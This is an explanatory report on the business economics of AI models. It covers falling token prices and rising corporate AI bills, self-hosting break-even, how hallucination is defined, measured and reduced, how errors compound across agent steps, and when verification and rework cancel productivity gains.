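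A real agent's bill is harder to predict than in this example, because the agent may take different steps each time. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at McKinsey, says one run of a task can cost up to 30 times as much as another (Estrada 2026, *McKinsey*). He advises companies to measure the cost per task instead of per token, along with how often the agent succeeds and how long people spend checking its work.

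### Why bills rise while prices fall

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents.

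The rate at which costs fall depends on what one measures. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell seven- to tenfold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, and two years later they fall 4.7-fold a year. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

Companies' bills don't fall at this rate, because few companies keep buying the same level of performance. According to Estrada, output from OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens in 2023. Output from Fable 5.2, a far better model, costs $40. For a company that has always bought one of the best models, the list price has fallen by about a third in more than three years.

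The prices businesses pay fall somewhere in between. Ramp found that its customers' average price per million tokens dropped 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September. At Epoch's average rate of 47% a quarter, it would have dropped about 72% in two quarters. Part of the 41% drop came from customers switching to cheaper models, so the price of any particular model may have fallen less.

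Meanwhile, companies are using more tokens. An insurer that replaced the single summary with the 20-call agent would use 39 times as many, so without caching its bill would triple even after a 13-fold fall in prices. Reasoning adds tokens to each call, and the total grows as more employees use the tools. Hämäläinen says that in software development, agents repeatedly inspect and rewrite entire programs and produce far more code than a person would.

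Recent spending data show both effects at once. AI spending by Ramp's customers rose slightly to its October record, while the average token price fell 21% in a month, according to Kharazian. If spending on tokens also rose slightly, businesses bought over a quarter more tokens than the month before. Hämäläinen adds that vendors keep some of the efficiency gains as profit.

### Firms that ran over budget in 2026

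Early in 2026, some companies treated high token use as a sign of progress. Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the processors that produce those tokens, said that an engineer on $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens. By the summer, Amazon and Meta had dropped their leaderboards (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*).

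Uber, the best-documented case, encouraged employees to use AI as much as possible and spent its AI budget for the year within about four months. It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each programming tool, with exceptions on request, according to the Chinese business column *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026).

Uber's use kept growing despite the limit. 新浪财经's *尽管使用量激增，优步仍削减人工智能成本* (2026) relays figures from an Uber engineer's blog post in August. Weekly requests to agents had reached 9.4 times their February level, while total AI spending had been flat since April. The cost per thousand requests was almost 34% below its April peak, using the same set of models. If spending was flat and each request cost a third less, requests grew by only about half after April, so most of the increase must have come between February and April, as the budget was running out.

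A change in pricing surprised some other companies. 赵 explains in *企业AI账单失控* that many employees had used AI through flat-rate subscriptions, which hid how many tokens they consumed. GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, moved to token-based billing around the time of Uber's cap. The bank Citi also switched from flat to usage-based pricing in June. On June 24 it turned off Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for its employees because they were using up most of its credits. Nolan (2026) reports this in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*, citing an internal email obtained by the news site 404 Media. Citi's staff could still use cheaper models.

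Some of the overspending was on tasks other than programming. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) describes a leaked recording in which someone at the consultancy Accenture named converting PDFs into slides as a big source of token use. According to a later memo, Accenture would pay centrally for $29 of Claude use per person per month and charge anything above that to project budgets. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) notes that Accenture denies having set a firm limit. Charging projects makes sense even without a limit, because the manager who approves the spending can see what the client gets for it.

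*AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' daily AI allowance from $300 to $200 in October. The lower limit still allows each engineer about $4,400 in a month of 22 working days. Landymore and 赵 also mention a company that spent $500 million on Claude in one month after setting no limits. Neither names the company, so the story is hard to check and should carry little weight.

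These companies exceeded their budgets because employees used the tools heavily. Token costs can therefore become a serious management problem after adoption, which is different from cost preventing adoption.

### Metered access or self-hosting

The cost of self-hosting an open-weight model depends much less on use than a metered bill does. The largest installations show this most clearly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. An ordinary company would buy or rent only a few machines, but it too would pay for them whether or not anyone used them.

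Self-hosting becomes cheaper when the fixed cost per year is less than the metered bill it replaces:

**break-even tokens per year = yearly fixed cost ÷ metered price per token**

As an illustration, say the insurer rents two machines with eight AI processors each, at $20 an hour per machine, and employs two engineers at $200,000 each to look after them. This would cost about $750,000 a year. At $0.68 per million tokens, the average price Ramp's customers paid in September, the insurer would need to process about 1.1 trillion tokens a year to break even with paying per token. That is roughly 300 times what Suncorp's summariser had processed in total.

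The true threshold could easily be higher. At 1.1 trillion tokens a year, the machines would have to process 35,000 a second, day and night, and two may not be enough. Stevens also found that business token use drops sharply at weekends, when a company's own machines would stand idle but a metered customer would pay very little. Falling prices raise the threshold further, which hurts anyone who commits early. At March's price of $1.15, the same insurer would have broken even at about 650 billion tokens a year, but six months later it would have needed 70% more.

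The comparison should also use the metered price of a model that does the job equally well. Ramp's figures imply that businesses paid about 7 cents per million tokens for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. If that model is good enough for the task, the break-even volume rises to about 11 trillion tokens.

TechRadar's opinion piece *AI's trillion dollar token reckoning* argues that companies cannot rely on a public cloud account and a vendor's API for much longer. That may be true for companies with very large and steady workloads, but most companies can save money more easily by sending simple requests to cheaper models. Blake reports that AT&T cut the cost of advanced tasks by up to 56% this way, and that it wants open-source models to handle 60% to 70% of its use, up from 40%. A company can also pay another firm per token to run an open-weight model for it. This is still rare. Ramp found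 that only 3.6% of businesses used services that offer such models, and some of those businesses may have used the services only for closed models.

Landymore warns that vendors currently subsidise tokens and that prices may never be this low again. Open-weight models offer some protection, since customers could switch to them if a vendor raised its prices too far. For many companies, control over sensitive data is the stronger reason to self-host, and it can justify doing so well below the break-even volume.

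### Testing the claim that cost blocks adoption

The argument that the price of models holds companies back has three premises:

1. The model costs a lot compared with the work it does.
2. Companies respond to that cost by cutting back or never starting.
3. If the price fell, they would deploy models much more widely.

Whether the model is expensive depends mainly on whose time it saves. Suncorp reports saving five to 30 minutes per review. For a handler who costs $40 an hour, that time is worth $3.33 to $20, so an 18-cent summary costs 1% to 5% of the saving. Without caching, the agent would cost $6.64 per claim, twice as much as five minutes of the handler's time.

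Coding agents cost little per task. A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* put the cost of leading agents at over $4 a task and cheaper ones at under 50 cents. For a programmer who costs $100 an hour, $4 covers less than two and a half minutes of work. But programmers can start many tasks a day, and the total can rival their pay. Landymore reports that an Nvidia executive spent more on AI for a research team than on the team's salaries. Kharazian found that the top 1% of Ramp's customers spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October, or about $122,000 a year at that rate. Most of these firms are venture-backed and work in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

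The median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month, less than the cost of half an hour of the claims handler's time. High prices are unlikely to explain such low spending, since a useful summary costs between two and 18 cents.

The price matters more when a company wants a model to do something that people never did by hand. Suppose a bank had Fable 5.2 read 100 million transactions a year for signs of fraud, at 500 tokens each. The input alone would cost $400,000, and the bank would save no wages to offset it. *Position* makes this objection to using large models for continuous, high-volume work. It recommends using small models only to extract the facts and ordinary software to apply the rules.

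The evidence that companies adjust to the cost is stronger than the evidence that they give up. Uber and Citi, for example, kept using AI after they imposed limits. Kelly (2026) reports in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* that the software company Cloudera found 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. That figure doesn't separate scaling back from redesigning, which may only mean switching to a cheaper model. Cloudera sells software for running AI on a company's own data, so it benefits if companies worry about their token bills.

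Lower prices have had a mixed effect so far. Kharazian describes spending growth as sluggish outside the top 1% of firms, and the number of Ramp's customers that pay for AI has grown only slowly, despite the large fall in prices since March. Customer service may be an exception. Its share of the spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Chatbots handle many short, similar questions, so falling prices should matter there. The timing is consistent with this, but the data don't establish that lower prices caused the rise.

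For the insurer's summaries, the fixed costs matter far more than the tokens. The integration project costs between $250,000 and $1.5 million, against $8,800 a year for tokens, so halving the token price would save $4,400 a year. If each summary saves 15 minutes and the insurer can turn that time into money, summarising 50,000 claims a year is worth about $490,000 a year after token charges. Ignoring maintenance, the cheaper project pays for itself in about six months and the more expensive one in about three years. With only 5,000 claims a year, the same projects would take about five years and 30 years to pay for themselves.

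Cost can therefore block adoption even where tokens are almost free, because many processes in a large company are too small to justify the cost of connecting a model to them. The manufacturing manager interviewed by S&P Global raised the same objection. Cheaper models would not change that manager's calculation much, but it would change if integration became cheaper, for example because agents did more of the programming or software suppliers built the model into systems that companies already use.

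## What hallucination is and how often it happens

A summary saves a claims handler time only if the handler can rely on it. In the second half of 2026, published error rates for leading models ranged from about 2% to more than 70%. The tests varied widely in difficulty and counted different things as errors.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with what people can verify about the world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the documents or instructions the user supplied. An unfaithful statement can still be true. If a model summarises an insurance claim and gives a burst pipe as the cause of the damage, but the file gives no cause, the summary is unfaithful even if a burst pipe was the cause.

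People often use "hallucination" for other faults that need different fixes. One is omission, where the model leaves out something important. Hollard's pilot, for example, produced no hallucinations but missed signs that customers were vulnerable. Another is an outdated source, where the model correctly reports a document that is no longer in force and the insurer has to fix its document store. A third is inconsistency, where the model answers the same question differently on different occasions. Nobody can detect this from a single answer.

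Faulty reasoning is harder to classify as hallucination or not. A model might read three invoices correctly and add them up wrongly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count some errors of this kind as hallucinations in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it wrongly answered two or three each time. For a business, it is more useful to treat miscalculation separately, because the model needs a calculator to prevent it, not a better document.

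Here are four statements that a model might produce at an insurer:

| The model's statement | What the handler finds | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "The builder's firm dates from 1987" (no documents supplied) | The company register gives 1978 | Hallucination: false about the world |
| "The builder blames a burst pipe" | The builder's report gives no cause | Hallucination: unsupported by the file |
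| "The policy pays for 12 months in a hotel" | Last year's policy did, but the current one pays for six | Outdated source |
| "The house is uninhabitable" | The power is off and the family has moved out, but nobody in the file calls the house uninhabitable | Borderline |

The last statement is a reasonable inference, and a lenient assessor would accept it. A strict one would call it unsupported, with some justification if the word "uninhabitable" entitles the family to a payment. The insurer can avoid the dispute by telling the model to label its inferences, but testers who disagree about such cases will report different hallucination rates for the same model. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* concludes that no widely accepted measure captures every kind of hallucination. Automatic grading adds errors because it can mark a correct answer as a hallucination when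 the answer key omits it.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to both stages of a model's training. They prove that a model will produce some false statements after the first stage, in which it learns to predict text, even if every statement in the training text is true.

The proof compares writing with a simpler task. Imagine a long list of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random but plausible errors. The task is to mark each statement as valid or invalid. Any language model can do this after a fashion, by accepting the statements to which it assigns a high probability. A model that wrote only true statements, with realistic probabilities, would also be good at the marking task. So where the marking task is impossible, the model must make mistakes in its writing:

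**error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in marking − two corrections**

One correction is the number of valid answers divided by the number of possible errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The other measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies, and the first stage of training tends to make this small too.

Birthdays illustrate the result. They follow no pattern, and only one of 365 possible dates is correct, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not seen. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it, much as an angler who keeps catching new species can infer that the lake holds others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage of training. It should rarely get capital cities wrong,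 because they appear many times. Most of what an insurer needs to know about a particular claim is at least as hard to predict as a birthday, and usually appears nowhere in the training text.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors remain because of the benchmarks used to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give credit only for correct answers, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake.

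Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can reliably answer 60 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first declines the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets ten more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. The second ranks higher, although an employee would be much better off with the first. On SimpleQA, a real test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

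The proposed remedy is to deduct points for mistakes and to state the deduction in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. For a model with probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is:

***p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3**

This is above zero only if *p* is above 75%. At 60% confidence, answering loses 0.6 points on average, and at 90% it gains 0.6. In the test of 100 questions, the model that guesses now scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the model that declines still scores 60. More generally, a threshold of *t* requires a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), so a 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

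### Objections and later tests

The proof applies only to models fresh from the first stage of training, which companies rarely use. It doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, though some readers take it that way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects that reading because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. The proof therefore explains where hallucinations come from, but readers can't use it to predict how often a finished product will produce them.

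*Innovation* (2026) raises the deeper objection that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as whatever the source of the training text contains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by assuming that all the training text is valid. Real training text contains errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise error rates above their minimum.

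The theory also has trouble explaining why models invent references to books and articles, which has been a notorious problem. These references usually appear in many places, so the theory implies that models should rarely get them wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, suggests that models store such references poorly. That may be right, but a theory is difficult to refute if it allows errors to be explained by either rare facts or a poor model.

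The argument about grading is easier to test, and the *Nature* version includes an experiment. Four leading models of late 2025 answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard, in which each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. The safeguard made errors much rarer but lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a penalty for mistakes, the safeguard raised every model's score. The experiment shows that ranking models by accuracy would count against a useful safeguard. It doesn't show that any developer has rejected one for this reason, and developers can choose to train for something other than benchmark scores. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on the tests.

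The same experiment suggests that stating the penalty is not enough. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. This matters to companies that hope to control a model through instructions alone. *I-CALM* (2026) studies that approach, stating the rewards and penalties in the prompt and leaving the model unchanged.

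Training can go further. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) taught six small open-weight models when to decline a question, using the probabilities they gave their own words. This worked about as well as training on answers that people had marked right or wrong. But the tests covered only short factual questions in English, and the models were far smaller than the ones most companies buy. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to flag individual uncertain statements within an answer, which would suit a claims summary better than refusing to write it.

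### Factual recall in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health and other fields. It is run by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares models. The test adds a point for each correct answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing when a model declines to answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the first version appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, even though the new version has dropped the questions that had become too easy.

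The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. Working back from the published scores gives approximate results per 100 questions:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
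|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly right | 37 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point | 54 | 46 |
| Score if a mistake costs 3 points | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. It might be the better choice for brainstorming, but Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly better when a wrong answer would do serious harm. The benchmark understates the difference in those cases because it deducts only one point for a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

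These questions are hard by design, so an employee asking about well-known matters should see fewer errors. The comparison between models is more useful than the absolute rates, and it changes quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had reduced the hallucination rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. A developer can therefore reduce a model's guessing without reducing its accuracy. But a newer model doesn't necessarily guess less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored seven points higher than its predecessor on the test, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. The score and the hallucination rate can rise together because a wrong answer loses only one point, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely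 to be right.

### Documents and professional questions

A model that summarises insurance claims works from the claim file, so its faithfulness to that file matters more than its recall of facts from training. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has measured this faithfulness since 2023 by giving models articles to summarise and using another model to look for statements that the article does not support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's researchers, found that models still add unsupported information or contradict the text even when given the relevant documents. Vectara later introduced a harder version of the test, but the models in its announcement, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Several generations of models have followed, so an insurer choosing one today would learn more by checking a few hundred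 summaries of its own claims.

Professional questions usually require a model to find, combine, interpret and report information. GDP.pdf, a test by the company Surge AI, has models answer questions about 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported pass rates of 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 26% for Claude Fable 5.1 in early September.

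The two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's answers that failed did not necessarily all contain a hallucination, because an answer also fails if it overlooks an exclusion in a footnote or misreads a chart. The test is also demanding, since an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. With about 13 criteria per document, a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet them all only about a third of the time. A lawyer or an underwriter might find an answer that met 92% of the criteria useful as a draft, but it would not be safe to send out unread.

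Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, based on 120 tasks from the legal software company Harvey. It checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets all the other criteria. This is closer to how a law firm would judge a memo with one invented clause.

### Being right once and being right every time

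Most of these tests report how often a model is right on a single attempt. A company that runs the same process thousands of times also needs to know whether the model will still be right when a question is repeated with slightly different wording. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured both. They wrote 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a formatting rule, and made four versions of each. They had 18 models answer each of the 544 questions six times.

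The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure, which also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts (91% versus 98%) but 29 points behind on the stricter measure (63% versus 92%).

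The 86% result is much better than one would expect if errors were random. A model that was right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, would get 16 in a row only about 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on questions it got wrong every time, so asking again would seldom have helped.

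The test probably overstates how often models fail at ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, though they and the models tend to fail on different tasks. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. An insurer should therefore expect more trouble with photographs of damage, scanned forms and charts than with typed letters. Many of the mistakes would also be hard to spot, because in 40% of the failures the researchers classified, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

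### What the technical remedies fix

Retrieval supplies information the model lacks, such as the terms of a customer's policy. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations. It doesn't help if the search finds the wrong document or an old one, and the model may still guess if the search finds nothing. The model can also misread the right document, as Vectara's tests show.

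Citing sources makes errors easier to find. A handler who can click through to page 17 of the builder's report can check a statement in seconds instead of searching the file. If ordinary software creates the link from the documents retrieved, the model can't invent the source, but the page may still not support the sentence that cites it. Citations also don't reveal omissions, because there is no sentence to attach them to. Checking citations still takes the handler time, which reduces the time the model saves.

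Letting a model abstain makes its answers more accurate, but it answers fewer questions. In a small test on older models, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combined an instruction to abstain with a separate check on the evidence. Hallucination rates fell to between 0% and 4%, but two of the three models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. An insurer could probably accept that, since a handler would answer those questions as before. It is harder to deal with cases where the model is confident and wrong, because nothing prompts it to decline.

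Ordinary software can automatically confirm that a policy number exists, that the invoices add up and that the date of loss falls within the period of cover. Such checks are cheap and very reliable, but they work only for facts with a fixed format. For free text, a company can have the model answer twice and compare the answers, although this can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In the *Nature* experiment, comparing answers reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, but it also reduced correct answers by ten percentage points and required at least two extra calls to the model.

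A second model from another vendor may catch some of those errors, but different models share some weaknesses. In one group of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, though the models had little trouble with the other three versions. Automatic judges work best when there is a short correct answer to compare with. Another model reviewed the answers that Kelly and colleagues' judge had marked wrong, and rated only 3% of them as possibly right. It is harder to judge whether a long summary is faithful. Vectara added a second leaderboard because existing detectors had limitations, and its automatic judge uses examples of hallucination marked by people.

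### How errors accumulate over many steps

An agent performs many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If every step has the same chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is:

**chance of success = (chance per step)^(number of steps)**

If a task has 20 steps and a model has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one task in five would contain an error.

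| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

An agent would need to succeed at 99.95% of steps to complete 99% of 20-step tasks without an error. This may help explain why most of the systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues took no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

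Real agents can do better or worse than the formula, because their steps are seldom independent. Errors may cluster on difficult cases, so an agent that handles typed claims almost perfectly but fails repeatedly on handwritten ones can average 99% per step and complete far more than 82% of its tasks. It would then make sense for the insurer to send handwritten claims to a person. Steps also differ in difficulty. If 19 steps are nearly certain to succeed and one succeeds 85% of the time, the agent succeeds about 85% of the time, and improving the other 19 barely helps.

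An early mistake can also cause later ones. An agent that misreads the date of loss will look up the wrong day's weather and may then reject a valid claim. These later errors make failed tasks worse. They also make the failures harder to diagnose, because the later steps may be correct given what came before. They don't reduce the share of tasks with no errors, since those tasks never had the first mistake.

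The formula also treats every mistake as final, but agents can correct themselves. If a program fails to run or a database search finds no matching policy, the agent can read the error message and try again. If it notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes, the effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.8%, and all 20 steps succeed about 96% of the time. Self-correction depends on feedback. Programming provides plenty of it, whereas a plausible but wrong sentence in a letter produces no error message. An agent that reviews its own work may also change something that was right.

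The general direction of the formula still seems to hold. Kelly and colleagues cite research in which agents' success dropped sharply as tasks became longer, and other work in which consistency improved more slowly than average accuracy. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 69%, in Artificial Analysis's test of office tasks in simulated business software. The score measures the share of each task's objectives that a model completed without breaking a rule.

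Where a person checks the work therefore matters as much as whether anyone does. In Allianz's Project Nemo, the person who approves a payment reads a summary of the agents' decisions. If each of the seven agents were right 99% of the time, independently, about 7% of claims would contain an error. The summary could describe every decision accurately and still pass on a mistake that the first agent made about the policy, so that person would need to see the policy as well.

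## When checking and redoing work cancels the saving

A claims handler who receives a model's summary of a claim still has to check that summary, and has to read the file anyway if the summary is wrong. The time and money spent on checking is called the verification cost, and redoing a task because the model's output was wrong is called rework. Together they can use up everything the model saves. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when this happens and a simulation of the result for one kind of team.

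### Break-even accuracy

The formula has three inputs:

- Accuracy (*E*) is the share of tasks in which the model's answer is right.
- The speed ratio (*η*, eta) is the time a task takes with the model when its answer is right, divided by the time it takes without the model. It includes writing the request and checking the answer.
- The rework penalty (*β*, beta) is the time lost on a wrong answer, also as a fraction of the time the task takes without the model. The employee loses this time and then does the whole task by hand.

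Averaging over right and wrong answers gives the working time compared with having no model:

**relative working time = *Eη* + (1 − *E*)(1 + *β*)**

The model saves time if the result is below 1, which requires:

***E* > *β* ÷ (1 + *β* − *η*)**

Suppose a handler needs 30 minutes to assess a claim by hand. If the summary links each statement to a page in the file, checking is quick, so *η* might be 0.7 and *β* 0.2. The claim then takes 21 minutes when the summary is right and 36 when it is wrong. The break-even accuracy is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. At 90% accuracy the average is 22.5 minutes, a saving of 25%.

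Without the links, the handler has to reread most of the file and notices errors late. If *η* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.5, a claim takes 27 minutes with a correct summary and 45 with a wrong one, and the break-even accuracy rises to about 83%. At the same 90% accuracy, the summaries now save only 4% of the handler's time.

| Accuracy | Easy to check (*η* = 0.7, *β* = 0.2) | Hard to check (*η* = 0.9, *β* = 0.5) |
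|---|---|---|
| 40% | No change | 26% more time |
| 70% | 15% less time | 8% more time |
| 90% | 25% less time | 4% less time |
| 99% | 30% less time | 9% less time |

Even a perfect model could save no more than 30% in the first case and 10% in the second. Once a model is fairly accurate, making its output easier to check saves more time than making it more accurate.

The formula understates the saving by assuming that any error means starting again, when a handler who finds one wrong date in a summary would just correct the date. It also assumes that employees catch every error, which overstates the saving.

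### From time saved to a return

The company also has to pay for the technology and for adopting it. Say the insurer's handlers spend 26,000 hours a year on these claims, at $40 an hour, which comes to $1.04 million. Saving 25% of that is worth $260,000, if the insurer can turn the time into money. Model charges of $10,000 leave $250,000. Casoria and colleagues spread one-off adoption costs, such as integration and training, over three years, so a $300,000 project counts as $100,000 a year. The return on investment (ROI), which is the saving minus the investment, divided by the investment, is then:

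**ROI = ($250,000 − $100,000) ÷ $100,000 = 150%**

When the summaries are hard to check, the same project saves $41,600 before model charges but loses the insurer about $68,000 a year overall.

Errors that nobody catches reduce the return further. Casoria and colleagues calculate how many a company can afford:

**missed errors per year < (yearly saving − yearly adoption cost) ÷ cost of each missed error**

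If each missed error costs $50,000, the insurer with the easily checked summaries breaks even when it misses three a year. With 50,000 claims a year and 90% accuracy, the model would produce 5,000 wrong summaries, and the handlers would have to catch all but three. But few mistakes in a claims summary cost nearly that much. At $50 each, the insurer could miss 3,000 and still break even. It therefore needs to know which errors are expensive, which it can't learn from a single error rate.

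### A simulated security team

Casoria and colleagues apply the formula to a simulated security operations centre, the team that watches a company's computer systems for attacks. Software raises alerts, and analysts decide whether each one is real, investigate it and write it up. The centre receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which about 208 need an analyst. Each of these takes 10, 30 or 60 minutes, depending on severity, and analysts cost between $59 and $101 an hour.

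The simulation sets both *η* and *β* at 0.75. A right answer then saves a quarter of the analyst's time, and a wrong one wastes the whole assisted attempt. The share of time saved is therefore the accuracy minus 75 percentage points.

There are six types of deployment. Three use a vendor's model through an API and three run on rented processors, and each has high, middle or low accuracy. The results in the table are calculated from the paper's average inputs. All amounts are percentages of what the centre would spend on analysts without a model, about $1.8 million a year.

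| Deployment | Accuracy | Labour saved | Technology cost | Left to cover adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API, high | 92% | 17% | 2% | 15% |
| API, middle | 87% | 12% | 0.1% | 12% |
| API, low | 58% | −17% | 2% | −19% |
| Self-hosted, high | 88% | 13% | 20% | −7% |
| Self-hosted, middle | 75% | 0% | 4% | −4% |
| Self-hosted, low | 45% | −30% | 4% | −34% |

Four of the six lose money before the centre spends anything on adoption. The other two make a profit only if adoption is cheap.

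A real company wouldn't know these inputs exactly, so Casoria and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of inputs for each case, at four levels of uncertainty, with standard deviations of 5%, 15%, 25% and 35% of the average. They looked for deployments with at least an 80% chance of profit. At 5% uncertainty, only the accurate API deployments qualified, and only when yearly adoption costs were below about 10% of the original labour cost. At 25% uncertainty and above, none qualified. In the worst tenth of outcomes, companies lost more than half of their adoption spending in almost every case.

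The paper concludes that most configurations are unprofitable. But the 80% standard is strict, and a deployment can fail it and still make money on average.

### Why autonomy mattered more than price

For the most accurate API deployment, a free model would improve the result by only two percentage points. Making wrong answers obvious at a glance, so that *β* was zero, would improve it by six points, and eliminating the human time spent on right answers, so that *η* was zero, would improve it by 69. Reducing *η* has the larger effect because it applies to the 92% of answers that are right, while *β* applies only to the 8% that are wrong. For the least accurate model, more answers are wrong than right, so the rework penalty matters most.

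The simulation gives the same ranking. With a 5% standard deviation, the highest adoption cost that the best deployments could bear rose from about 10% of labour costs to 20% when *β* was zero, and to between 80% and 90% when *η* was zero.

But the last figure assumes that analysts spend no time on right answers and still find and redo every wrong one. They couldn't do that by checking the model's work themselves, though an automatic test could find the errors in some tasks. In security work, an error that nobody finds may let an attacker in. Using an average cost of $10.22 million for an American data breach, Casoria and colleagues calculate that the fully automated centre could afford about one extra breach every seven years. If it handled 8% of its alerts wrongly, it would make more than 40,000 mistakes in that time. Most would probably be harmless, but the centre would have to be very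 sure of that before it stopped checking.

The simulation therefore supports investing in models and processes that need less checking. It doesn't support simply telling analysts to check less.

### How far to trust the simulation

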